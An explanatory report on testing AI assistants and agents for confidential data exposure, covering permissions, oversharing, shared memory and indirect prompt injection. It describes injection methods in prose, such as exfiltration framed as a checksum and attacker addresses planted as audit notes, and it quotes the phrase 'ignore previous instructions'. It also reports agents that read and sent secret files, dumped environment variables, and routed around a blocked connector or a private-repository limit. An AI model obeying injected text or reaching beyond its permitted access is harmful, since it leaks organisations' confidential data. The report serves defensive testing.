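# Testing AI deployments for confidential data exposure, and why exposure grows with deployment

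## What an AI deployment is and what a security test of it asks

An AI deployment is a language model together with the data, tools, permissions and software through which an organisation uses it. Companies connect these models to mailboxes, document archives and customer databases so that staff can ask questions in plain language and hand over routine work. The same connections may let other people reach confidential data. A security test of a deployment checks whether they could, who could do it, what they would have to know or control, and what they would get.

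Whether a deployment exposes confidential data depends only partly on the model. Two companies can buy the same model and face very different risks if one connects it to a public price list and the other connects it to its personnel files.

### A procurement assistant

A manufacturer might give its purchasing staff an AI assistant that reads suppliers' emails, searches the company's contracts and drafts replies, which the staff check and send. Suppose a steel supplier emails to ask for a higher price from March, and an employee asks the assistant to draft a reply.

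The model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It works only on the text in its context window, which is as much as it can take in at once. For this request, the assistant's software fills the window with the company's standing instructions, the buyer's request and the supplier's email. It still has to fetch the contract, a step called retrieval. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes the usual method: the software turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searches an index for the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the context. Here the closest passages should come from the steel supplier's own contract, but some may come from a competitor's contract for the same steel.

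A tool is a function, such as searching the archive or saving a draft, that the surrounding software can run for the model. The model writes a request, the software carries it out, the result goes into the context window, and the model chooses the next step. This loop repeats until the task is done, the budget runs out or the model refuses. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools in this way. A connector is a link that lets the agent read from or act in another system. The procurement assistant has two connectors, one to the purchasing mailbox and one to the contract archive.

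The AI company Anthropic said it released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, because developers had to build a separate link for each system (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). In the Model Context Protocol specification, a host is the AI application, a client is the connector inside it, and a server is the service that offers data and tools. The specification requires hosts to get the user's consent before any tool runs, and it tells developers to distrust a tool's description of itself unless it comes from a trusted server. It also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, so whether the user sees and understands a consent prompt depends on whoever built the application.

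### Exposure, exploitability and risk

Exposure is the confidential data and systems that someone could reach through a deployment, whether or not anyone has tried. For the procurement assistant, it covers every contract the search can open and everything in the mailbox. CISA's *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines exposure similarly, as a lack of protection that allows access to information, or to capabilities an attacker can use to get in. NIST's *Exposure* entry, from the US standards institute, instead defines it as the extent to which an organisation is subject to a risk, which brings in likelihood. Leaving likelihood out lets a company work out its exposure from permissions alone, before any attack.

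Exploitability is how easily an attacker with specified knowledge and means can turn exposure into access. Testers can only assess it for a particular attacker. For example, a supplier who can only send emails, a criminal who has taken over that supplier's mail account, and a buyer with a login are three different attackers. Dehghantanha distinguishes five classes of attacker, including a "malicious content provider" who only controls something the system will read and may never use the system itself.

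A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. Several of the definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry also include weaknesses that could be triggered by accident. An exploit is a technique that uses a vulnerability to breach security. One NIST definition of risk combines the potential impact of a threat with the likelihood that it occurs.

Exposure and exploitability can come apart. Suppose the manufacturer starts with an assistant that searches the whole contract archive but has no access to email. Three buyers at head office use it, and its answers appear as plain text on their screens. The exposure is large. A supplier, though, has nowhere to write anything the assistant will read and no way to see what it answers, so for a supplier the exploitability is low. (For the three buyers it is as high as it can be, since all they have to do is ask.)

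Now suppose the company builds a second assistant, which answers suppliers' emails by itself and can open only the published delivery terms. Anyone with an email account can try to steer it, and each reply shows the attacker whether the last attempt worked. Exploitability is high, but there is almost nothing to steal. A tester who reports only that they compromised this assistant in ten minutes has told the company very little about its risk.

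### Three ways out

Confidential data can get out because an outsider steers the assistant, because an employee sees something they should not, or because the assistant leaks it during ordinary work.

Steering usually happens through indirect prompt injection, in which someone changes what the assistant does by placing instructions in content it reads while working for someone else. For example, a supplier could put instructions in an email or an attached document.

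An employee can get confidential data without tricking the assistant. If a trainee in purchasing asks what the company pays its consultants, and the search runs under an account that can open everything in the archive, the trainee gets an answer. Dehghantanha notes that retrieval can return documents a user isn't entitled to see wherever developers have not tied it to the company's access controls. An employee might also learn something confidential from documents they are allowed to see. CISA's entry for data aggregation describes how someone can combine pieces of data and learn something more sensitive than any single piece. For example, delivery dates, volumes and site addresses from a dozen routine contracts might together reveal an unannounced factory.

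A deployment can also leak confidential data without an attacker. In the steel case, retrieval has returned a passage from a competitor's contract. The model uses the competitor's price in the draft to argue against the increase, and the buyer skims the draft and sends it. The confidential price has now gone to the firm that will profit most from knowing it. Testers who only imitate attackers will miss this kind of leak.

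### The confused deputy

Steering works because the assistant is allowed to do things that the person steering it is not. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its authority gets it to use that authority for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that recorded statistics about how people used the programming language. For this, engineers gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

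Hardy traced the fault to a program that had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. He also observed, more importantly for AI deployments, that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler a new permission. To foresee this, an engineer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

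The procurement assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the company's authority to search contracts, and it takes in text from suppliers, who have no such authority. Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own permission. The customer would give the compiler a token that both identified a file and allowed writing to it, and the compiler would keep a separate token for its statistics. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that such a clean fix will work for language models. He calls them "inherently confusable" because they don't distinguish instructions from data.

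His advice is to assume that the confusion will happen and to limit the damage. He estimates the possible damage by imagining the worst an attacker could do with the assistant's tools. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. If the rule were applied strictly, the procurement assistant could read the steel supplier's email and then open only what that supplier is entitled to see. It could still quote the supplier's own contract but could not compare the price with a competitor's, which is probably a good part of what the buyers wanted it for.

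### Least privilege

Least privilege, an older and milder rule, gives a program or person only the access its task needs. *AI Security*, a page where the testing firm SRLabs describes the tests it sells, illustrates the usual failure with an assistant that handles support tickets. The assistant needs to read the user's own ticket and the public help articles, but it can also read every other ticket and the internal wiki, call the system that administers user accounts, and use a login token that works outside the application. The example is an illustration based on the general pattern of SRLabs' findings. The same comparison for the procurement assistant might look like this.

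| Capability | Needed to answer a supplier | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email the buyer has open | yes | yes |
| Search that supplier's contracts | yes | yes |
| Save a draft reply | yes | yes |
| Search other suppliers' contracts | sometimes | yes |
| Read the rest of the purchasing mailbox | no | yes |
| Open legal dispute files in the same archive | no | yes |

The access in the last two rows exposes data without benefiting the company, so the company can remove it without loss. The "sometimes" row is harder to decide because the buyers would lose something if that access were removed. Most real arguments about an assistant's permissions are about rows like this.

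### Willison's three conditions

An attacker who has confused the assistant still has to get the data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together make theft possible: the assistant has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. A tester can look for the stores, sources and exits that meet these conditions. A store is any place where the assistant can read confidential data. A source is any place that the assistant reads from and an outsider can write to. An exit is any means by which data the assistant handles can reach an outsider. An attack path is one combination of a store, a source and an exit that a single assistant connects.

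The procurement assistant has at least one of each: suppliers' emails are a source, the contract archive is a store, and the replies are an exit. The buyer who checks each draft narrows that exit but may leave others open. Willison also counts as exits any web request the assistant's software makes, including one that loads an image, and any link it offers for a user to click. A single connector can fill more than one role. The purchasing mailbox is a source, and also a store if it holds confidential correspondence. Willison gives the example of a connector to the code-hosting service GitHub that could read public comments, open private code and publish changes, so it met all three conditions alone.

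Willison's evidence is a list of seventeen products in which researchers had reported this kind of theft by June 2025, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. He noted that the vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. The list shows that the pattern recurs across companies, but not how many deployments meet the three conditions and have never leaked. Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick a system that meets them, but the conditions establish only that a path exists. The chance that an attempt succeeds varies with the model and the defences around it. The conditions also describe only theft in which an attacker steers the system. The trainee who reads the consultants' fees needs only a data store and a login, and the steel price went out without any hostile text.

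### Kinds of test

Companies can order several different kinds of test called AI security testing. In a penetration test, according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors working under specific constraints try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. The manufacturer might give assessors two weeks and a test mailbox, and ask them to find as many ways to reach the contracts as possible. Some of those ways may bypass the model. SRLabs checks configuration and identity first and the model last because, in its experience, the easiest way in has been an ordinary software or permission mistake.

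Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, with the owner's permission. The team starts with a goal, such as obtaining the steel contract, and takes any route a real thief might. In the exercise CISA describes, a blue team defends the system and a neutral white team enforces the rules, so the company also learns whether its staff notice the attack. People in AI often use the term more loosely for any session of hostile prompting, so a buyer should ask which kind of test is being offered.

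In a permissions audit, the auditor lists what the assistant's accounts can open and compares that list with what the work requires, as in the table above. The audit measures exposure directly, without an attack, but does not measure how hard the data would be to get.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and attacks that researchers run against many models or agents to compare them, commonly by attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. It doesn't cover the manufacturer's archive or who can write to its mailbox. SRLabs makes a similar complaint about public leaderboards and argues for measuring models on a client's own material. Penetration testers and red teams do work on the actual deployment, but they measure only whether they can exploit it in the time they have, so a more patient attacker might still find a way in that they missed.

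Test results often include CVE numbers and CVSS scores. A CVE number identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability in a shared catalogue, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. For example, CVE-2025-32711 is a data-theft flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, but *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, states that it is "not a measure of risk". The database publishes scores for the flaw itself and leaves each organisation to adjust them to its own circumstances. A flaw in a mail connector therefore has the same published score whether the connected archive holds stationery orders or merger papers.

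### The claim

Dehghantanha writes that agentic AI "vastly enlarges the attack surface", meaning the set of ways an adversary can get into a system. This report examines the more specific claim that new deployments increase exposure, and often exploitability as well. Exposure almost certainly increases, since an assistant connected to a new data store can reach what is in it. Exploitability may not increase in every case. If the manufacturer connects its assistant to an internal parts catalogue, suppliers gain no new place to write and no new way to get data out, so they may be no better placed to steal the steel contract than before.

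SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into something like a web form, grew in a similar way before declining. David C recalls that these attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites were built around databases and few of their owners had dealt with the problem. Better defaults then made the attacks rare. He expects that prompt injection could rise in the same way as companies build AI into most of their applications. He is much less sure that it will then decline, because database engineers had a way to keep commands and data apart, and nobody has yet found one for language models.

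## What data an assistant can reach, and on whose authority

When a trainee asks an assistant what the company pays its consultants, the answer depends on which account the assistant searches with. It may use the trainee's account, one assigned to the assistant, or that of whoever built the assistant. A company can use all three arrangements at once, and the trainee may see the same chat window each time.

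Suppose four of the manufacturer's files are relevant to the question. Everyone can open the purchasing policy, which tells staff to get three quotes before they hire a consultant. A spreadsheet of consultants' day rates has been on an old project site since 2021, when a manager opened the site to the whole company and forgot about it. Only finance and legal can open the consultancy contracts. The fourth file is a finance analyst's private notes on which consultants to drop. The analyst has also built an assistant for budget questions that searches with the analyst's login. The assistant's own account, which engineers call a service account, can open the whole shared archive but not employees' private folders.

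| What the trainee can get | Trainee's account | Service account | Builder's login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Forgotten spreadsheet of day rates | yes | yes | yes |
| Consultancy contracts | no | yes | yes |
| Analyst's private notes | no | no | yes |

### Delegated, service and inherited authority

Under delegated authority, the assistant searches with the permissions of the person asking. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, works this way. Microsoft describes its data access as "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions". The trainee can't get the contracts but can get the spreadsheet, because the company never restricted access to that site. Delegated authority offers much less protection against a supplier. When the head of purchasing asks for a summary of a supplier's email, the assistant reads it while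 holding the head of purchasing's access, so it can still become a confused deputy.

Under service authority, the assistant uses its own account for everyone. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent that helps developers across a company and runs on enterprise credentials. A developer who has no access to a code repository can get its contents by asking the agent, because the repository checks the agent's permission, which is valid, and never receives the developer's name. Goel's remedy is an on-behalf-of token, a credential that lets an agent act for a particular user without exceeding that user's rights. The company then has to manage the tokens, and the agent can do less by itself. Goel's argument is based on the design of such systems. His experiment tested other risks, so it didn't measure how often employees get data they shouldn't.

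Inherited authority means the assistant keeps using its builder's login. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, a builder can connect a tool with their own credentials, and the agent then uses those credentials for everyone. Microsoft warns that users might then retrieve information or take actions that only the builder's account permits, but it leaves the option on by default.

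Builders have an ordinary reason to choose the builder's-credentials setting. Duffy (2026), writing on a Microsoft support forum, wanted colleagues to be able to ask an agent about data in ServiceNow, a system for handling IT requests. Duffy had read-only access, considered it sufficient, and looked for a way to make the agent use it for everyone, which the setting allowed. Read-only access stops colleagues from damaging anything, but it doesn't prevent leaks, because data can leak just by being read.

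Microsoft recommends the builder's login for low-risk lookups, such as finding a support team's phone number, and a separate sign-in by each user wherever a company must restrict data to particular people. A Microsoft notice reposted by itelio gave 25 August 2026 as the date from which administrators could block builders' credentials altogether. The block is off by default, and turning it on makes scheduled agents fail because nobody is there to sign in. A company that wants an agent to work overnight therefore has to give it authority that doesn't depend on a user signing in, which is probably why service accounts and stored logins will persist even in companies that understand the risk.

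### Oversharing and lost friction

The forgotten spreadsheet is an example of oversharing, which means giving more people access to a file than need it. Microsoft's list of common causes includes default settings that share with everyone, and folders whose permissions no longer match those of the site that contains them. Microsoft has also observed that people often upload files without checking the folder's permissions, and that some prefer sharing a file with a large group to picking out individuals.

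Old sharing links are less of a problem than broad groups. According to Microsoft, creating a company-wide link doesn't put the file into everyone's search results. Colleagues gain access only when they click the link, and can then find the file by searching, though pasting the link into an email to many people gives all of them access at once. By contrast, adding the group "everyone except external users" to a site opens it to the whole workforce. An auditor who simply counted company-wide links would overstate what an assistant can find.

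Files can stay open to the wrong staff for years before anyone notices. *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder*, a case summary from the European Data Protection Board, describes documents containing personal data in Microsoft Teams folders that staff could open without needing them for their work. The problem began when the university started using Teams in August 2018, and an employee discovered it in February 2024.

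Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, argues in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) that the designers of permission systems assumed this difficulty would deter curious people, but agents "don't get frustrated or tired". An employee might have needed weeks of opening folders to find the day rates. In a few seconds, an assistant can search everything that employee is allowed to open, so the same loose permissions now protect much less.

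Before Copilot existed, employees could already search whatever they had access to in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing company documents. But they had to suspect that a file was there, guess a word it contained and then read it. An assistant that retrieves by meaning requires none of this, and it can bring up a confidential file for someone who wasn't looking for one. In the comic video that prompted John's article, an employee asks Copilot to help write her goals for the quarter and learns from a restructuring plan that her job ends in February. The story is invented, but it could happen in any company that leaves such a plan on a site its employees can open.

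Microsoft says Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view. If the software works as described, turning Copilot on gives nobody new access rights. But the company deploying it may not have meant to grant the rights people already have, and those rights may have been of little use before. Bargury argues that the trainee is allowed to open the same files as before but can now find the interesting ones with almost no effort. Exploitability therefore rises for an attacker who has only an employee's login.

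Microsoft and Bargury largely agree on the facts. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* acknowledges that Copilot makes existing access "far more visible and efficient", and calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying it. They differ more on what to do first. Microsoft tells companies to find and close the overshared files, and to keep checking because new ones appear. People Matters also reported Bargury comparing efforts to keep sensitive data out of an agent's reach to "a game of Whac-a-Mole". He would rather assume that agents will find the data and focus on detecting when they do. Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, so Bargury has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

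Microsoft's assurance covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, which uses delegated authority, but it can't extend to a Copilot Studio agent that runs on its builder's login, as Microsoft's own warning about those agents shows.

How often employees see something they shouldn't is much less certain. Bargury says Zenity has seen "many cases" but gives no number. In an Australian government trial of Copilot, some participants reached documents that they should not have had permission to open, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*. One comment in the evaluation blamed poor data management and explicitly not Copilot. That is fair, but the staff still found the documents by using Copilot. The security vendor Concentric AI found that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025, as reported in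 TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025), though many of those requests presumably came from people entitled to see the records.

### The Copilot confidential-label fault

A company can also restrict the assistant without restricting the person using it. It can label a document or email confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label, even for a user who is allowed to open the original. According to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025), Microsoft extended these policies to email between June and September 2025, but only for messages sent on or after 1 January 2025. Older emails were therefore not covered even when the policies worked.

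Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) includes a small test of how the policy should behave. The writer sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it could find a reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft had already fixed a bug that made Copilot summarise this kind of message.

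Customers reported the fault on 21 January 2026. On 3 February Microsoft published service notice CW1226324, attributing the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Microsoft had begun deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem, according to a record of its alerts that The Stack saw. The patch was still rolling out on 10 February, and on 18 February Microsoft was contacting some of the affected users. By 20 February, TechInformed (2026) reported, the patch had reached most affected environments. The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", and The Stack suspects that this mild wording is why the fault went largely unnoticed for two weeks.

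Microsoft told The Stack that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. It acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails anyway. According to a BBC report relayed by Shrivastava (2026) in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, NHS England, which had posted a notice about the fault on its IT support dashboard, said the emails stayed with the people who wrote them and no patient data was exposed. TechInformed noted that Microsoft's public notices did not include when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

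Copilot was summarising users' own sent and draft emails back to them, so this fault alone probably couldn't have told the trainee anything new. It is better evidence that label-based controls can fail. Permissions worked but the DLP policy didn't, so a company that relied on the policy to keep certain material away from the AI altogether did not get the protection it had configured. As far as anyone could tell, the failure was confined to two folders. A tester who had planted a labelled email only in the inbox would have seen Copilot refuse and concluded that the policy worked.

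### Exposure during routine work

Coding assistants often have the same access as the developer's computer, which can be far more than the task requires. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two incidents, neither involving an attacker, that the security company NordLayer found with its monitoring product and reported in November 2026.

In one case, a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an external AI service each time. Later, while working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all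 the computer's environment variables (settings that a computer passes to its programs, often including passwords), which exposed more credentials. At that point, its output described the secrets as leaked and recommended replacing them.

The engineer had asked for a code review, and the assistant needed only one token for it. Everything else was exposed because someone had stored it in the same place as the token. Whether this counts as a breach depends on what the company's contract with the AI provider allows. TechRadar reports no misuse of the credentials. Goel's experiment suggests that the behaviour is not a one-off. In one scenario, which Goel designed to show the risk, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 accessed secrets in environment variables in all ten runs without defences. In another, it used a command shell in four out of ten runs when reading and writing files would have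 been enough.

In NordLayer's other incident, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch information from Confluence, the company's documentation platform, but the official MCP connection seemed to block those pages. The employee asked whether an API token, a credential that lets software log in, would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it would. The employee was presumably entitled to read the pages, so the company had restricted the connector but not the employee's own access. Users can bypass that kind of restriction by giving the assistant another credential for the same system.

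Two anecdotes from a company that sells monitoring don't establish how common such incidents are. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports a larger count from another security firm, Glow. Developers like to attach screenshots to a proposed code change, but the command-line tools that agents use couldn't attach images to private projects on GitHub, so the agents put the images in public projects and linked to them. Some of the screenshots showed client information and financial data. In one case agents saved this workaround as a "skill", a stored set of instructions, and many of them then used it for every development ticket.

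### Stored results and memory

Agents can store data as well as habits, which is a harder problem because every step can comply with the rules. Suppose the finance director asks the assistant for the average day rate the company pays consultants. The assistant reads the contracts using the director's permissions, works out €1,400 and saves the figure in a memory that all the company's assistants share. A week later the trainee asks the same question. The assistant still can't open the contracts with the trainee's permissions, but it finds the figure in memory and answers. The archive's access controls don't prevent this because the assistant doesn't need to open the contracts again.

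*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) gives an example in which even the stored result looks harmless. A finance agent combines customers' incomes with their transactions and saves a list of 12,400 high-value customers. The list contains only customer numbers and has no confidentiality label. When a marketing agent asks for high-value customers, the shared memory supplies the list, which is based partly on incomes that marketing has no right to see.

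Some products partly avoid the problem. Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps conversations in the asking user's own history, so the trainee would not get the director's old answers that way, though someone who changes departments might still have answers drawn from files they can no longer open. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, a Copilot response also takes the most restrictive sensitivity label among its sources. This would help with the day rate if someone had labelled the contracts, but not with the customer list if nobody had labelled the income data. The Norwegian university NTNU, in its document *Copilot*, advises staff not to ask Copilot to remember sensitive information, and instead to give the context again in each conversation.

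Sangaraju and Vissa propose that the memory record where each result came from. Suppose an agent computes a result *a* in *k* steps. Let Cᵢ be the database columns that it reads in step *i*, and let S be the company's list of sensitive columns. The sensitive data behind the result is then

D(a) = (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ) ∩ S

The memory gives a result *a* to a department *d* only if D(a) ⊆ P(d), where P(d) is the set of columns the department may read. For the customer list, D(a) includes income, which marketing may not read, so the memory withholds the list. It then looks for an older result that passes the check. If there is none, marketing's agent has to compute its own list from the columns it may use.

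In Sangaraju and Vissa's experiments, a memory that checked only the content of stored results leaked across departments at rates of 18.8% to 25.5%. Their check eliminated this leakage and still let departments reuse about 82% of what they would otherwise have reused. The leakage rates depend on the databases and permissions tested, so a company's own rates could differ. Sangaraju and Vissa note that the absence of leakage with their check follows from a proof and is not an independent finding. The proof assumes that the memory has recorded every column an agent used. When they removed part of the records, leakage persisted until 75% to 90% of the information was present. Their automatic recorder also has gaps, including database views and stored procedures.

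Other designs track less. Collaborative Memory, as Sangaraju and Vissa describe it, records which agents and resources contributed to each stored item but allows or refuses access to the item as a whole. They also cite GateMem, a benchmark of shared memory in settings such as hospitals and offices. No method tested on it controlled access robustly without becoming less useful.

Even with complete records, Sangaraju and Vissa's own check can miss sensitive information that someone has already converted into another form. If an analyst once used income to sort customers into gold, silver and bronze, and nobody added that new column to the sensitive list, the memory will return the gold customers when marketing asks for them. Sangaraju and Vissa consider this the most serious gap for real use.

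## How text written by an outsider comes to direct the assistant

A steel supplier with only an email account may be able to direct the procurement assistant, because the model cannot reliably stop the supplier's text from acting as an instruction.

### One stream of text

The company's instructions, the buyer's request and the supplier's email form one continuous text in the model's context window. Markers called role tags show where each piece came from. Developers train models to give the most authority to the company's instructions, less to the user's, and none to material fetched by a tool, which the model should treat only as information.

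The software converts each token of this text into a list of numbers. In an ordinary model, the word "send" starts with the same numbers in the supplier's email as in the buyer's request. The model combines the numbers for all the tokens, including the tags, to calculate which token should come next.

When an assistant drafts a reply to a supplier's email, the email has to affect the draft. If the supplier writes that the price will rise in March, the reply should mention March. But the same computation also determines whether the assistant writes a reply or searches for a competitor's contract, and nothing in it limits the email's influence to the wording of the reply. A role tag makes the model less likely to obey an instruction in the email, but the tag is only one of many influences on what the model does.

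The tags that mark a text's source can have only a weak influence on how a model processes it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured this influence by wrapping the same passages of web text in different tags and training a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal numbers. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then put real users' messages inside the tags for tool output. In four models, the classifier still rated the text 76% to 88% likely to be the user's. A model may therefore process a supplier's instruction much as it would a buyer's request if the two are worded alike.

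The classifier's rating also predicted what an agent would do. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a secret file, keeping the command fixed and varying the text around it. The agent complied 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. In all of the highest-rated versions, the surrounding text simply stated that the command came from the user. The models tested were mid-sized, so the strongest commercial ones may distinguish the roles better.

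Other researchers have tried to build a firmer boundary between instructions and data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined this separation and introduced a way to measure it. No model in its tests separated the two reliably, and neither better prompts nor extra training solved the problem. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model itself by rotating the list of numbers that represents each token of data, so that "send" starts out with different numbers in an email than in a request. This improved separation scores even without special safety training, but it doesn't guarantee separation, because the model then combines both kinds of token in one calculation.

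### Why the SQL comparison misleads

In SQL injection, an outsider's text goes into a database command. If a website looks up customers by name, a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name might make the database list every customer.

Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The software gives the database a command with an empty slot for the name, and passes the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot. Even if the visitor types a valid database command, the database only searches for a customer with that text as their name.

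In December 2025, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre explained why the centre objects to equating prompt injection with SQL injection, after noticing that many people with web security experience assumed the two were much the same. A SQL query can reserve a slot for outside data, and the database won't run what fills it as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, and its prompt has no such slot. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model receives both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's as text to continue.

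Developers can train a model to favour the recruiter's instruction, mark the CV as data or try to detect the attack. David C accepts that these measures can make attacks harder. The SQL comparison is dangerous because it could lead a developer to install one of them and consider the problem solved. He warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

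David C objects to expecting the same fix for prompt injection and SQL injection, but comparing them is still useful for finding weak points. Course slides from UT Austin group the two as an "old bug class" and teach students to look for an untrusted source that can influence a dangerous action, which works for both kinds of attack.

### The indirect form

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in text that the model retrieves. They found that text on a web page, invisible to the person viewing it, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code.

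Greshake and colleagues also described several ways to deliver the instructions. An attacker can email them, publish them where a search will find them, or persuade someone to paste them into a chat. The first message can be a very short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so a filter that checks only the email may miss most of the attack. Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to steal data from assistants that could read and send email, and researchers later demonstrated data theft by email against Microsoft 365 Copilot in an attack called EchoLeak.

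### From commands to business rules

Early attacks were often crude. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), someone could edit a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions, and models would often follow them. Current models mostly resist this. In one test by Ye and colleagues, a web page contained a fake user command to send out a secret file, and all but one of the models complied at most 2% of the time. A supplier who tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and send over every contract will probably fail.

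The same request can succeed when it looks like part of the job. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a canary (a harmless, marked secret), told it to send the secret only to one trusted server, and then asked it to summarise a web page. The agent, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, did not leak the secret under ten kinds of fairly obvious attack. But when the page presented the secret as a required checksum, a value used to confirm that a document is intact, the agent attached it to the summary and sent both to the attacker's server in all 20 trials.

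Rahman and Kim also removed the agent's instruction to protect the secret. The obvious attacks still failed, and the success rate of the reworded ones rose only from 32% to 38%, which is within the variation between runs. The agent was apparently following what looked like a formatting requirement, not being persuaded to break a rule, so the rule made little difference.

The experiment used a simple, one-step agent running on a model that is now old. Success also depended heavily on wording. Five paraphrases of the checksum page succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, and thirteen pages built around new pretexts all failed. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 trials, though Rahman and Kim couldn't tell why. Their results show that a model's refusal of an obvious command is poor evidence that it will refuse the same action described differently.

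### Underspecified authorisation

An attacker's text can also fill in a detail that the user left open when approving a task. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) calls this underspecified authorisation. The assistant can then do what the attacker wants while appearing to do what the user asked.

In the main example, an employee asks an agent to update the customer record for ACME and email a summary to the account owner. The employee hasn't given the owner's address, so the agent has to find it. The record contains a note that looks like an audit log entry. According to the note, the routing for this account has changed and summaries should go to a compliance address. The agent sends the summary to that address, which belongs to the attacker.

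The employee did authorise an email about ACME, and a changed address is ordinary in a customer record. The attacker only had to get the note into the record, which might be easy if, for example, the company's software automatically saved customers' emails as notes.

Dingeto and Leeney tested three kinds of gap, which these requests illustrate.

| What the user asks for | What the user leaves open | What the outsider supplies |
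|---|---|---|
| A summary of this week's meetings | Which links to include | A link to the attacker's site, presented as required reading |
| A summary emailed to the account owner | The owner's address | The attacker's address |
| Replies to urgent messages | What the replies should say | A phrase or code to include |

Explicit limits helped a great deal. When users told the agent to update only the description of a ticket, text suggesting that it also change the priority worked at most 2% of the time on every model tested. Limits that depend on judgement probably help less. If an employee tells the agent to answer only urgent emails, for example, an attacker can write one that seems urgent.

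Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, a company that sells integrations for AI agents. They also chose scenarios where an attack had already worked at least once against one model, so their results are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how common it is.

Their remedy for replies is to have the software take the address from the original message, regardless of any instructions in its text. For ACME, the equivalent would be to use only the address in the official account-owner field. This would stop the attack, but the agent would also ignore a genuine note from a colleague who had recorded a change of address in the wrong place.

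### Why filters struggle

A filter has to decide whether text is an attack before the assistant acts on it. David C argues that blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is of little use because an attacker can rephrase the instruction in endless ways. A better filter judges the meaning of the text, but an attack's meaning may be ordinary.

OpenAI describes an email that outside researchers used to attack ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring, and asked the recipient to review employee data, finish job descriptions and check the budget with finance. Further down, it claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about new employees.

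Much of that email could have come from a colleague. A filter could not recognise the attack without information on whether the meeting had taken place and whether the company used that compliance system. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The procurement assistant has the same difficulty when a supplier asks for the signed contract to go to a new legal department, because suppliers do sometimes move these departments.

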